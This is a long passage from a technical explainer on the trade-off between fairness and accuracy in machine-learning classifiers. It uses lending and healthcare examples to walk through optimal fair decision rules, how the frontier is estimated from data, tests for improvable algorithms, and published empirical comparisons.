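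Much of that gap reflects how common serious illness was in each group. Predicting that nobody would be seriously ill gives error rates of about 6% and 2%, and the models improved on these only modestly. The error rate also counts a missed patient and a false alarm equally, which a hospital might not want.

The second dataset contained 101,766 records of diabetes care, and the task was to predict whether a patient would return to hospital. Men and women both had error rates of about 39%, whichever group the rule was designed for. Fairness and accuracy barely conflicted, so fairness could not justify a policy that raised both error rates.

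The theorem gives the shape of the frontier but not its location or slope. Its main version covers two groups and uses the same loss to measure accuracy and fairness, so it doesn't apply directly to approval rates. In the worked example with evenly spread probabilities, a threshold of 0.5 gives both groups an error rate of 28.75%, the lowest possible for either. The combined frontier is therefore a single point, even though closing the approval gap lowers accuracy.

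### What if the rule may not use group membership?

Laws in some places forbid lenders to set different thresholds by race or sex. Menon and Williamson worked out the best rule for this case too. If the groups are equally large and q is the probability that someone with the applicant's features belongs to group A, the bank should approve when

p > ½ + λ(2q − 1)

With λ = 0.1, an applicant whose features suggest an 80% chance of belonging to group A faces a threshold of 0.56, even if the applicant is in group B. Some members of the disadvantaged group therefore face a higher threshold because they resemble members of the other group.

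This restriction can greatly increase the accuracy lost in reaching parity. In the worked example, suppose the bank sees only each applicant's p. Between 0.2 and 0.8 the two groups are equally common, so changing decisions there doesn't affect the approval gap. Applicants above 0.8 are all in group A, and those below 0.2 are all in group B. To reach parity, the bank has to refuse people between 0.8 and 0.9 and approve people between 0.1 and 0.2. It would still approve those between 0.5 and 0.8, so it would refuse some of the safest applicants while approving riskier ones. Parity now lowers accuracy by 8.75 points, seven times as much as with group-specific thresholds.

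Real applications contain more information than this, and a model can often infer the group from it. In an example using the Adult census data, Wilms and Heitz trained a logistic regression on 5,000 people without the protected attribute, then applied 10,000 pairs of group-specific thresholds to 40,222 others. The best pairs dominated the models from Liu and Vicente's list method, which had no access to group membership. Wilms and Heitz chose and evaluated those pairs on the same data, so their frontier looks slightly too good.

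Some of the difference came from the blurred cut-off in Liu and Vicente's model, which had nothing to do with group membership. The blurring made the model do worse even at the most accurate point, where both groups should have the same threshold. When the approval gap was about five points, the model approved people at lower estimated probabilities in one group than in the other, so it approximated group-specific thresholds without being given anyone's group. Wilms and Heitz expect other methods to do the same where the model is flexible enough, although this is only one example.

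Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, extended the rule without group membership to any number of groups and outcomes. Under demographic parity, each possible prediction i gets a score,

scoreᵢ = pᵢ + Σ λᵢₐ(1 − qₐ/sₐ)

and the classifier chooses the prediction with the highest score. Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i given the person's features, qₐ is the probability that the person belongs to group a, and sₐ is that group's share of the population. The sum is over the groups, and the λ values depend on the limit on disparity.

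For example, a lender might estimate that an applicant has a 0.45 probability of repaying on time, 0.40 of repaying late and 0.15 of defaulting. Suppose the only adjustment is a λ of 0.1 on "on time" for group A, which makes up half the population, and the applicant has an 80% chance of belonging to that group. The score for "on time" becomes 0.45 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.8/0.5) = 0.39, which is below the 0.40 for "late", so the prediction changes to "late".

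The theorem assumes only that some classifier meets the fairness requirement exactly. This is always true for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, because a classifier can give everyone the same prediction. The theorem covers equalized odds, which Wilms and Heitz's theorem does not. But its constraints use rates with fixed denominators, so they don't express equal positive predictive value. Ties between scores may also still require random choices.

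Zhang and colleagues also give a smoother version that is easier to compute. It adds a reward for randomness, weighted by τ, and chooses prediction i with probability proportional to exp(scoreᵢ/τ). Because the reward slightly changes the problem, the solution can fall short of the true frontier. With m possible predictions, the extra error is at most τ ln m, or 1.1 percentage points for τ = 0.01 and three predictions.

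### When is banning an input harmful?

Liang and colleagues show that a developer who can use group membership can set each group's error independently. On the combined frontier, the worse-off group then always has its lowest possible error, and the developer can narrow the gap only by raising the other group's error.

In the group-balanced example, using each group's own best rule gives errors of 10% and 10%, which improves on every option that doesn't use group membership. In the group-skewed example, the same approach gives errors of 10% and 20%. Someone who would choose errors of 14% and 20% because they prefer the smaller gap gains nothing from this approach.

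Liang and colleagues apply this reasoning to regulators. In their model, a regulator decides what information an organisation may use and can add noise to it. The organisation then chooses the most accurate algorithm, ignoring the gap. They prove that banning the use of group membership leaves the regulator worse off, whatever balance of accuracy and fairness the regulator prefers, if and only if the other inputs are strictly group-balanced. "Strictly" excludes cases where the two groups' errors are equal under either group's best rule. The result assumes that each group's best rule is at least as good for the organisation as having no information.

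Banning inputs other than group membership can make sense when group membership is unavailable. In one example, half the members of each group qualify for something. A test identifies qualified people perfectly in group 1 but is right only 60% of the time in group 2. Without the test, both groups have an error of 50%. With it, the errors are 0% and 40%, so both groups benefit, but the gap between them grows from zero to 40 percentage points. A regulator who cared only about the gap would ban the test.

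If the regulator could add noise to group 1's scores alone, both errors could be 40%, which is better for everyone than a ban. Liang and colleagues prove that when group membership is available, every regulator does worse by banning an input that would change some decisions in each group. They suggest that the US Supreme Court's ruling against affirmative action could therefore give some universities a reason to stop using test scores.

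This argument holds only if the regulator can choose exactly how much noise to add, and for whom. A regulator who can only allow or ban an input may prefer a ban even when a carefully designed alternative would be better.

### How far are existing models from the limit?

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) uses the best possible frontier to separate two causes of unfairness. Aleatoric discrimination comes from the data distribution, so no model trained on the same features can avoid it. Epistemic discrimination comes from choices made during model development. The paper measures this second kind as the difference between a model's accuracy under a fairness limit and the highest accuracy possible under that limit.

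In the worked example, the best rule with an approval gap of 12.5 points has an accuracy of 70.9%. A model with the same gap and an accuracy of 69% is 1.9 points less accurate, and better development could recover that difference. The fairness limit also lowers the best rule's accuracy by 0.3 points, and this loss would remain unless the bank obtained better features.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* calculates the limit using the statistician David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments. Blackwell called one source of data more informative than another if adding noise to the first could reproduce the second. Anyone making a decision can then do at least as well with the first source as with the second. Wang and colleagues use this theory to work out which combinations of correct and incorrect predictions are possible in each group.

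"Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination: Fundamental Limits of Fairness Interventions" found that the best existing fairness methods removed most epistemic discrimination on standard tabular datasets, which it described as overused. Another algorithm could therefore add little on those datasets, but there was still considerable room for improvement when some of the data were missing.

The limit and the other theorems about the best possible frontier assume perfect knowledge of the data distribution. Researchers with a finite sample have to estimate the frontier, as *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) does for the frontier of Liang and colleagues.

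## How accurately can the frontier be estimated from data?

A developer has only a sample of people, so every point on a plotted frontier is an estimate.

Suppose a bank tests a model on 1,000 applicants, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. If the model's true error rate is 20%, the measured rate has a standard error (its typical distance from the truth) of about 1.3 percentage points. If the model approves about half of each group, the standard error of the approval gap is about 4 points, mostly because group B is small. Disparity is measured as the absolute value of this gap, so chance differences in either direction count as unfairness. Even a model that truly approves equal shares of both groups would show an average disparity of about 3 points.

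### Lucky models

Keeping only the undominated models makes a frontier look too good. If 100 models all had a true error rate of 20% and their test results varied independently by chance, the lowest measured error would be about 16.8% on average. A developer who plotted the results would put the luckiest models on the frontier and discard others that are just as good. In practice, the models make many of the same mistakes, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

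Choosing the models on one sample and measuring them on another corrects this bias. Some of the chosen models will probably be dominated on the second sample, but discarding them and reporting the second-sample results for the rest would bring the bias back.

Imperfect training has the opposite effect. If no candidate is as good as the best model in its class, even an accurate measurement of the candidates understates what the class can achieve. A plotted frontier can therefore be above or below the true one.

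### Estimating the edge of the feasible set

In *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Yiqi Liu and Francesca Molinari estimate the combined frontier without training a collection of candidates. They use the feasible set, which contains every pair of group errors that some decision rule could produce. This set is convex because they allow random decisions.

They describe the set by its support function, which records how far it reaches in each direction:

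h(q) = the largest value of q₁e₁ + q₂e₂ in the feasible set

Here e₁ and e₂ are the group errors and q is the direction. In the direction (−1, 0), which points towards lower error for group 1, the reach is minus the lowest error that group 1 can have. A direction that points equally towards lower error for both groups leads to the rule with the lowest average of the two errors. Each direction also gives a straight line that the set touches but doesn't cross, and together these lines determine the whole set.

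The reach is fairly easy to calculate because a rule can treat each combination of features separately. Suppose two groups are the same size and equally common among applicants with a certain credit history, and 70% of those in group A and 40% of those in group B would repay. Approving all these applicants is a mistake for 30% of group A and 60% of group B, while refusing them all is a mistake for 70% and 40%. If group B's errors have weight w and group A's have weight 1 − w, approval is better when w is below two thirds. Making the better choice for every combination of features, then averaging over the population, gives the reach in that direction.

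With real data, the repayment rates are estimates too. Choosing whichever decision has the lower estimated error favours decisions whose error happens to be underestimated, much as choosing among trained models does. Liu and Molinari therefore assume that the two decisions are nearly tied for only a few people. Features with a limited number of values, such as the number of dependants, can violate this assumption, so Liu and Molinari suggest adding a little random noise to them.

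Their 2024 draft estimates the rates with polynomial regression and requires them to change very smoothly with the features. With ten features, the rates must be differentiable at least 15 times. The 2025 revision uses debiased machine learning, which limits how much errors in the first-stage predictions affect the final estimate.

As the sample grows, the estimation errors in all directions jointly approach a normal distribution. This lets Liu and Molinari test claims about the frontier as a whole. One test asks whether a policymaker should consider banning group membership as an input. If group 1's best rule gives errors a₁ and a₂, and group 2's best rule gives b₁ and b₂, the null hypothesis is

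(a₁ − a₂) × (b₁ − b₂) ≥ 0

The product is negative for the group-balanced example in the previous section and positive for the group-skewed one. If the data reject the null, the inputs are strictly group-balanced. Liang and colleagues' theorem then implies that a ban would make every point on the frontier worse.

A second test checks whether an existing algorithm has a less discriminatory alternative. For an algorithm with group errors of 20% and 30%, the possible improvements are the other pairs with errors no higher than these and a gap of at most 10 points. A straight line can separate these pairs from the feasible set if the algorithm is on the frontier, but not otherwise, because the two regions then overlap. Liu and Molinari search all directions for the line that comes closest to separating them, and reject the hypothesis that the algorithm is efficient if that line fails by more than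 sampling error would explain.

The methods also estimate how far an algorithm's errors are from the fairest point on the frontier, which is the most equal efficient option. The revision applies the methods to hospital care management and finds alternatives on the frontier that improve both accuracy and fairness.

### Can an existing algorithm be improved?

A regulator may care about only one algorithm, and may have to respect practical limits such as the number of places in a programme. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, designed a test for this situation. An alternative improves on the algorithm if it is more accurate for each group and has a smaller disparity. The null hypothesis is that no permitted alternative is an improvement.

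The analyst randomly splits the data in half, trains a candidate on one half, and uses the other to test whether the candidate is better for group 1, better for group 2 and fairer. All three results must be statistically significant, so the overall p-value is the largest of the three. Auerbach and colleagues calculate the p-values with the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by repeatedly drawing new samples from the test data. The test is valid however the analyst found the candidate, because the analyst did not use the test half to find it.

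The result still depends on the random split, and an analyst who wanted to prove discrimination could keep splitting the data until one split gave a low p-value. Ten independent attempts at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time. Auerbach and colleagues repeat the split several times and reject the null only if the median p-value is below half the significance level (0.025 for a 5% test). They prove that enough repetitions make the test harder to manipulate than a single split. At the 5% level, seven repetitions would be enough if the p-values were independent.

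They applied the test to a commercial algorithm that a large hospital used to enrol patients in an intensive care-management programme. The data covered 43,202 white and 5,582 Black patients. The hospital automatically enrolled people with risk scores above the 97th percentile, so the candidates also had to enrol about 3%. Accuracy for each group meant the average number of active chronic illnesses that its enrolled patients had in the following year, and disparity was the difference between the groups. The candidates used a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. These are averages over seven splits:

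| | Existing algorithm | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Illnesses per enrolled Black patient | 6.54 | 7.60 |
| Illnesses per enrolled white patient | 5.13 | 7.35 |
| Difference | 1.41 | 0.25 |

The candidates selected sicker patients in both groups and removed most of the difference between the groups. The median p-value was 0.0001, which is strong evidence that the existing algorithm was inefficient by these measures.

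Auerbach and colleagues then tested for improvements of particular sizes. The difference fell by 82% in the table, but the test supported a reduction of at most 64% without loss of accuracy for either group. Measured accuracy rose by 16% for Black patients and 43% for white patients, but the test supported a gain of only 9% for both groups without increasing the disparity. A regulator could defend the smaller figures with much more confidence.

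The result depended heavily on the choice of objective. The existing algorithm predicted health costs rather than illness, and when Auerbach and colleagues measured accuracy by the expected costs of enrolled patients, they found no statistically significant improvement. A hospital that could show a legitimate need to find expensive patients might therefore still defend its algorithm.

A result like this doesn't prove that the algorithm is efficient, because the sample may be too small or the method for finding candidates too weak. Auerbach and colleagues prove that the test will eventually detect an improvement if the search method converges to one as the data grow, but they leave open which methods do so in particular applications.

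### What limited data do to each group

Even a developer who knows exactly which point on the frontier to aim for will miss it, because the model has to be trained on a sample. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, by Alireza Fallah, Michael Jordan and Annie Ulichney, studies how large the miss is and who bears it. In the October 2026 version, two groups have different linear relationships between features and outcomes, but the developer must use one linear model for everyone. The developer wants to minimise

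λ × (group 1's error) + (1 − λ) × (group 2's error)

where error means average squared error. If the inputs are group-balanced, varying λ from 0 to 1 traces the combined frontier. This is always the case when both groups have equally noisy outcomes.

Estimation error can affect the two groups unevenly. Suppose, for example, that the model has one feature, whose average square is 1 in both groups. The best coefficient is 1 for group 1 and 3 for group 2. With λ = 0.5, the target coefficient is 2, but a limited sample gives an estimate of 2.2. The errors below exclude noise that no model could remove.

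| Coefficient | Group 1 error | Group 2 error | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (target) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.2 (estimate) | 1.44 | 0.64 | 1.04 |

Estimation raises the average error by only 4%, but it raises group 1's error by 44% and lowers group 2's by 36%, which creates a large gap where the developer wanted none. Another sample might favour group 1 instead. Fallah and colleagues show that estimation can still harm one group more than the other on average over many samples, because the groups' features may vary by different amounts and the estimates may be biased.

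The best way to train the model depends on what the developer already knows. A lender that knows the features of all its applicants but the repayment outcomes of only a few should estimate each group's coefficients separately, then combine them using the known spread of the features. A lender without that information should minimise the weighted squared error on its sample. In either case, under Fallah and colleagues' assumptions, no other method can reduce the worst-case loss by more than a constant factor.

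Not knowing the spread adds another source of error. In the example, suppose the lender knows that the two best coefficients are 1 and 3, but the feature's average square is 1.2 in its sample of group 1 and 0.8 in its sample of group 2. It would then choose a coefficient of 1.8 instead of 2. If both groups had the same best coefficient, this kind of sampling error would do no harm.

The best way to divide a sampling budget is different for these two sources of error. When the spread is known, the lender should collect more outcomes from groups with more weight in its objective, noisier outcomes or more influential features. In the one-feature example, the best sample sizes are in the ratio λσ₁ to (1 − λ)σ₂, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the two groups. If the weights are equal and σ₁ is twice σ₂, a lender that can collect 900 outcomes should collect 600 from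 group 1 and 300 from group 2.

When the spread is unknown and the groups are very different, Fallah and colleagues recommend more equal samples, even if the lender gives one group more weight. The error in the last example came from the difference between the two groups' sampling errors, so a large sample of one group can't make up for a small sample of the other. Collecting more data on a group doesn't give it more weight, since λ is chosen separately.

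A developer who hasn't chosen λ needs a guarantee that holds for every λ at once, and Fallah and colleagues prove one. With high probability, the distance between the target errors and the trained model's errors shrinks in proportion to the inverse square roots of the two groups' sample sizes. With 10,000 people in one group and 400 in the other, the inverse square roots are 0.01 and 0.05, so more data on the larger group would barely help. Quadrupling the smaller sample would halve its contribution.

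The exact results apply to linear models and squared error. An approximation for logistic regression and similar models also shows uneven effects on the two groups.

### When the bank never sees the outcome

All these methods assume that the sample includes everyone's outcome. A bank usually learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, a problem known as selective labels. Courts have the same problem because they can't observe whether defendants they keep in jail would have missed a hearing.

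Suppose a bank approved 600 of 1,000 applicants and 60 of them defaulted. The error rate among approved applicants is 10%, but the overall error rate could be from 6%, if all 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, to 46%, if they would all have repaid. More data of the same kind would not narrow this range.

Liu, Molinari and Velez examine what can still be learned when accuracy means the share of correct decisions and disparity means the gap in approval rates. The gap doesn't depend on outcomes, so the bank knows it exactly. Comparing rules is harder because the missing outcomes affect both the existing rule and its alternatives. If the refused applicants would have defaulted, the existing rule looks better and a rule that approves them looks worse. Liu, Molinari and Velez therefore check whether any single set of assumptions about the missing outcomes would put the existing rule on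 the frontier.

Sometimes the data can show that a rule is inefficient even though some outcomes are missing. Suppose loan officers approved 80% of applicants with a certain credit history, and 90% of those approved repaid. At least 72% of all applicants with that history would repay if approved, even if everyone refused would have defaulted. A rule that refuses all of them must therefore make more mistakes than one that approves them all. If these figures hold in both groups, and such applicants are equally common in each, approving them all also leaves the approval gap unchanged. Whenever the data rule out efficiency, Liu, Molinari and Velez can construct a single alternative rule that, whatever the missing outcomes are, improves accuracy for both groups without increasing the gap.

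A stronger assumption makes it possible to estimate the frontier itself, for any measures of loss. The assumption is that people with observed outcomes are as likely to repay as others with the same recorded features. If the bank approved a quarter of the applicants with a particular credit history, each of their outcomes can count four times to make up for the missing ones. The assumption fails if loan officers relied on something they didn't record, such as an impression from an interview. The method also requires every kind of applicant to have had some chance of approval, which isn't true of a bank with a strict cut-off. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its software and empirical applications are still in development.

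### Why some methods beat a published frontier

Chai and colleagues showed that adjusting thresholds can give better trade-offs than the frontier that Kim and colleagues built by randomly changing a classifier's decisions. Suppose a classifier approves 80% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in one group. Randomly rejecting half of the people it approved would reduce these rates to 40% and 15%. Raising the threshold until it approves 40% of repayers would instead keep the highest-scoring applicants, and might approve only 8% of defaulters.

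If the same change could reduce the false positive rate by 7 points in one group and 4 in the other, the developer could reduce both rates by 4 points without changing the gaps in true and false positive rates. If half of all applicants would default, accuracy would rise by 2 points.

Chai and colleagues estimate the frontier without choosing a fairness method. They treat each group's true positive rate and true negative rate (the share of defaulters the bank refuses) as four numbers to optimise. Accuracy is a weighted sum of them:

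accuracy = Σ s × [p × TPR + (1 − p) × TNR]

The sum is over the two groups, where s is a group's share of the population and p is its base rate. The gaps in approval rates and in true and false positive rates are also simple functions of the four numbers, so a computer can quickly find the highest accuracy for each limit on disparity.

Without further restrictions, the answer would be perfect prediction. Chai and colleagues therefore cap overall accuracy at what ordinary training achieves. They also cap each group's accuracy at the better of the results from training on everyone and training on that group alone. They estimate the caps by training several times from different random starting points.

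They describe the result as the supremum, or least upper bound, of the achievable trade-offs, but the caps may be too low. Ordinary training minimises a surrogate loss on training data, which doesn't guarantee the highest accuracy on test data. In Balashankar and colleagues' experiment on Adult, a network trained with a fairness penalty was more accurate for all four groups than the same network trained without it.

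The estimate can also be too high, because the four rates may satisfy the caps even if no model can produce them. The bank in the first section had an accuracy of 78% in each group, with true positive rates of 0.90 and 0.75 and true negative rates of 0.60 and 0.80. If 78% were the cap, Chai and colleagues' method would allow all four rates to be 0.78, so the estimated frontier would include equalized odds with no loss of accuracy. To achieve those rates, the bank would have to reverse a set of decisions of which exactly half were wrong, and it may not be possible to find enough of them.

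The feasible region is therefore a quick estimate of an upper bound, not a guaranteed one. It is useful for spotting methods that are far from the best, but a model just below the estimated frontier may have no room for improvement.

### Reporting uncertainty

Anyone who publishes a frontier should use separate data to train models, choose among them and measure the chosen ones. Bootstrapping the test data shows how uncertain the finished models' measurements are, but it leaves out the variation from training, which can be estimated by repeating the whole process on several random splits. Anyone publishing a frontier should also report the number of people in each group and, for measures such as equal opportunity, the number of repayers in each group, because a small group can make the disparity estimate very uncertain even when the overall accuracy estimate is precise.

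Comparisons between models should use the same test set. Suppose two models disagree on 60 of 1,000 applicants, and the first is correct on 40 of those and the second on the other 20. The first model's accuracy is 2 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 3.5 points. Treating the two results as if they came from separate samples would more than double the standard error, and the interval would then include zero.

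Covering a whole curve with 95% confidence requires a wider margin of error than covering a single point. With separate 95% intervals at 20 points, the chance that at least one misses the true value would be 64% if the errors were independent. A simultaneous confidence band avoids this by covering the whole curve with 95% probability.

If no alternative is significantly better than the chosen model, the developer should also state how large an improvement the test could have detected. With 1,000 applicants and two models that disagree on 60 of them, the test would usually miss a true improvement of one percentage point.

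## How much accuracy does fairness cost in practice?

In published comparisons, the accuracy lost by making a model fairer has ranged from no measurable amount to more than 13 percentage points. The loss depends on the task, the method and which labels the researchers count as correct.

### Four public programmes

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied four programmes that could not help everyone who needed it. Three of the studies were partnerships with governments, and the fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, a US charity through which teachers raise money for their classrooms.

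| Project | Predicted outcome | Places | Share with outcome | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 500 | 12% | Race and ethnicity |
| Housing inspections, California | Violation within a year | 500 | 43% | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| School dropout, El Salvador | Student doesn't return next year | 10,000 | 25% | Over-age students and others |
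| Classroom funding, US | Request not fully funded in four months | 1,000 | 24% | Richer and poorer schools |

Accuracy here meant precision, the share of the selected people or places that had the outcome. This is a demanding measure when a programme has few places to give. If precision in El Salvador fell by one point, the programme would miss 100 more students who were going to drop out and select 100 more who were not. Those 200 extra mistakes would lower ordinary accuracy by less than 0.07 points in a yearly cohort of about 300,000 students.

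Rodolfa and colleagues measured fairness by comparing the groups' true positive rates, as equal opportunity does. Without adjustment, the rate was 50% higher for white people in the jail project, and the disparity in El Salvador was as large as 250%. The researchers used past data to calculate how many places each group needed for equal rates, keeping the total fixed. They then gave each group that many places in a later cohort, whose outcomes they had not used in the calculation.

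Disparities shrank substantially, and precision changed by no more than one point in any project. None of the precision changes was statistically significant, but with only five to ten time periods per project, their small size is more convincing than their lack of significance.

A simple calculation shows how the loss of accuracy can be so small. Suppose a programme moves 50 of its 500 places to another group, and the people who gain places are on average 4 percentage points less likely to have the outcome than the people who lose them. The programme then makes two fewer correct selections, and precision falls by 0.4 percentage points.

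Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that fairness reduces accuracy less when a programme has few places, because it then selects only people with high scores, among whom the outcome is common. Small changes to the thresholds can then close a large gap between groups. They expect accuracy to fall more in programmes with more places, or where the data predict outcomes much less well for one group. In the jail project, though, the adjustment made essentially no difference to precision for any number of places they tried.

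More elaborate methods did not help. Choosing the best model separately for each group left larger disparities for Hispanic people, who were about 11% of the cohort, probably because the choice relied on too few cases. The researchers also trained a model with Zafar and colleagues' constraint and selected the 500 people with the highest scores. This selection was no fairer than one from an unconstrained model, because the constraint doesn't control who ends up in the top 500.

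### Do new methods beat adjusted thresholds?

Papers on fair classification often report that a new method has a better trade-off than earlier ones. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that many such comparisons are misleading. The new method may start from a better underlying model, or it may leave some disparity while the post-processed model it is compared with must remove all of it.

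Their remedy is "unprocessing", which takes a fair model and resets each group's threshold to the value that gives the highest accuracy, ignoring disparity. This shows how good the model's underlying scores are. In the invented example below, disparity is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

| Model | Accuracy | Disparity |
|---|---|---|
| A, trained without a fairness requirement | 82% | 0.30 |
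| B, trained with a new fairness method | 79.5% | 0.05 |
| B after unprocessing | 81% | 0.28 |
| A with thresholds adjusted to match B's disparity | 80% | 0.05 |

At first, neither A nor B dominates the other. Unprocessing shows that A has the better scores, and adjusting A's thresholds produces a model that dominates B.

Cruz and Hardt tested 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, including some with no fairness method. They ran 11 evaluations on six datasets, training 50 versions of each combination, or 1,000 models, per evaluation. In each evaluation, they picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, then adjusted its thresholds to reach each level of disparity. On separate test data, this model matched or dominated all the others at every level, within the 95% confidence intervals.

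Fairness methods were still useful on three of the five main census tasks, where one of them produced the model with the most accurate scores. But the advantage came from the scores themselves, which anyone could combine with different thresholds. A researcher who claims to have advanced the frontier should therefore show that the new method beats adjusted thresholds on the best scores available, including those the method itself produces.

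*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports that a new training penalty gave the smallest approval gap of the methods compared at most levels of accuracy, and that many of the other methods quickly became less fair as accuracy rose. This is evidence that the penalty improves on those methods, but whether it moves the frontier depends on how it compares with adjusted thresholds.

Cruz and Hardt's evidence covers equalized odds on tabular data, with group membership available when the model makes decisions. Hardt and his co-authors had already proved that adjusting thresholds is nearly optimal when a model's scores are close to the best possible under squared error. Modern methods probably produce such scores on census data, but they may not on images or text. The experiments also compare methods by how much accuracy they lose, and even the smallest possible loss can be large.

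### Where the cost was larger

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) compares four mitigation methods with ordinary training on US census tasks. On average, one raised accuracy by 0.16 percentage points and another lowered it by 0.01. The other two lowered it by 1.03 and 13.27 points. A developer who tried only the last method might conclude that fairness requires a large loss of accuracy.

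Feature mixing, the method with the gain, also shows why average accuracy is not enough. It widened the average fairness gap between intersecting groups by 0.41 points, and in 30.7% of cases its overall performance was acceptable while harm to some subgroup got worse.

Ordinary tuning can also affect the apparent loss of accuracy. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which sensible settings for the learning algorithm improved fairness with no loss of performance. If a researcher tunes only the fair model or only the baseline, the comparison partly measures the effect of tuning.

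The choice of datasets is another weakness. According to *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), most methods for balancing those two kinds of fairness were still tested on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. Cruz and Hardt deliberately left out COMPAS and German Credit, citing measurement bias in COMPAS and inputs that reveal the outcome. German Credit has only 1,000 records, from 1973 to 1975, and each person's sex can't be recovered from its coding.

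### Scoring a whole set of trade-offs

Researchers often reduce a method's entire trade-off curve to its hypervolume, the area its models dominate when measured from a bad reference point. Suppose the reference point has an error of 0.40 and a disparity of 0.30, and two methods produce these models:

| Method | Model | Error | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | V | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Second | W | 0.15 | 0.22 |
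| Second | X | 0.30 | 0.02 |

V dominates a rectangle with an area of (0.40 − 0.20) × (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.040. For the second method, we add the areas of two strips so that the overlap between the rectangles counts only once:

(0.30 − 0.15) × (0.30 − 0.22) + (0.40 − 0.30) × (0.30 − 0.02) = 0.012 + 0.028 = 0.040

The scores are equal, but a bank that can accept a disparity of 0.10 would have an error of 0.20 with the first method and 0.30 with the second. A bank with a limit of 0.05 could use only the second.

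The ranking also depends on the reference point. If the reference point's error is 0.35 instead of 0.40, the first method scores higher, 0.030 to 0.026, but if it is 0.50, the second does, 0.068 to 0.060. A distant reference point also inflates the scores of useless models. With the reference point's error and disparity both set to 1, the bank's classifier U from the first section, which approves everyone, would by itself score 0.53 out of a possible 1.

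Hypervolume also leaves out dominated models, so a method can score well even if many of its settings work badly. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* therefore adds an "inverted" hypervolume, which is larger when a method produces worse solutions. A user who plans to adjust the trade-off after training needs both scores, because they might choose any setting.

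*A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework for Analyzing Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs* (Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues, 2025) combines hypervolume with measures of how many efficient models a system offers and how widely and evenly they are spread. The combined score is the area these measures enclose on a radar chart. In one simulation, a system with a single fixed model had a hypervolume of 0.24 and an area of 0.12, while a system with eight efficient models had a hypervolume of 0.09 and an area of 0.43. Someone relying on the combined score would choose the second system, although its models were generally worse. Özbulak and colleagues consider hypervolume the more reliable guide.

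They also compared two neural networks, a vision transformer and a DenseNet, on medical images. On retinal photographs, with obese and non-obese patients as the groups, the vision transformer had the higher hypervolume (0.70 against 0.64). On chest X-rays, with men and women as the groups, the DenseNet had the higher hypervolume (0.86 against 0.79). These scores help rank the systems, but a hospital could not use them to calculate how many more diagnoses it would miss by choosing a fairer model.

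### When the recorded labels are biased

All these comparisons treat the recorded outcomes as correct. If past managers rejected good candidates from one group, a model that repeats their mistakes will look accurate, and a fairer model may look worse even if it identifies good candidates better.

Wick, Panda and Tristan, in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested how label bias affects the tradeoff between fairness and accuracy. They used simulation because the test requires knowing both the true and the biased labels. In one experiment, they treated the reoffending records in COMPAS as true and sampled the data so that the groups had equal reoffending rates. They then added bias to the labels and trained models on them. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the biased labels but more accurate when measured against the true ones.

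At low levels of label bias, demographic parity improved true accuracy only if the groups' true rates were equal. When Wick and colleagues kept the original difference between the groups, demographic parity reduced true accuracy at first and improved it only once the label bias was large enough.

Another experiment in the paper simulated selection bias by including fewer positive examples from the protected group in the training data. Two fairness methods that relied on the training data overcorrected and disadvantaged the other group. A third method, which equalised the groups' average predictions on separate unlabelled data, stayed close to parity and was more accurate than ordinary training. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the conference that published the paper, objected that this method assumes the unlabelled data are fair, and that all the experiments used synthetic data. The meta-review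 recommended accepting the paper for its ideas but called the experimental validation lacking.

### How a constraint can undo bias

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proved that equal opportunity can lead to the most accurate classifier even when the training data are heavily biased. To apply one of its illustrations to lending, suppose group B has 900 people and the best rule approves the half with the better credit histories. Two thirds of that half would repay, as would one third of the other half. Now suppose two thirds of group B's repayers are missing from the training data.

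| Group B | Would repay, all | Would repay, in data | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better histories | 300 | 100 | 150 |
| Worse histories | 150 | 50 | 300 |

In the training data, refusing everyone in group B makes 150 mistakes, while the rule that is most accurate for the real group makes 200. Ordinary training therefore refuses everyone in group B, which is wrong for half of the real group, whereas the most accurate rule is wrong for a third.

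Suppose group A has 1,800 people, the same proportions and complete data. The best rule approves two thirds of the recorded repayers in each group, so it satisfies equal opportunity even in the biased data. Under this constraint, a bank that refused everyone in group B would also have to refuse everyone in group A. That would make 1,050 recorded mistakes, compared with 800 for the best rule, so training with the constraint would produce the best rule.

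Demographic parity would not work here because it would exclude the best rule, which approves half of group A but only 42% of the group B members in the data. Equalized odds works when repayers are missing from the data but not when they are wrongly recorded as defaulters. If half of group B's repayers were wrongly recorded, the best rule's false positive rate in the data would be 44% for group B and 33% for group A.

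Blum and Stangl's general result covers missing examples and wrong labels together. Let r be group B's share of the population and η the error rate of the best rule. In group B, β₊ and β₋ are the shares of true positives and negatives that stay in the data, and ν is the share of the remaining positives that the data record as negative. With unlimited data, the constraint recovers the best rule if

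(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

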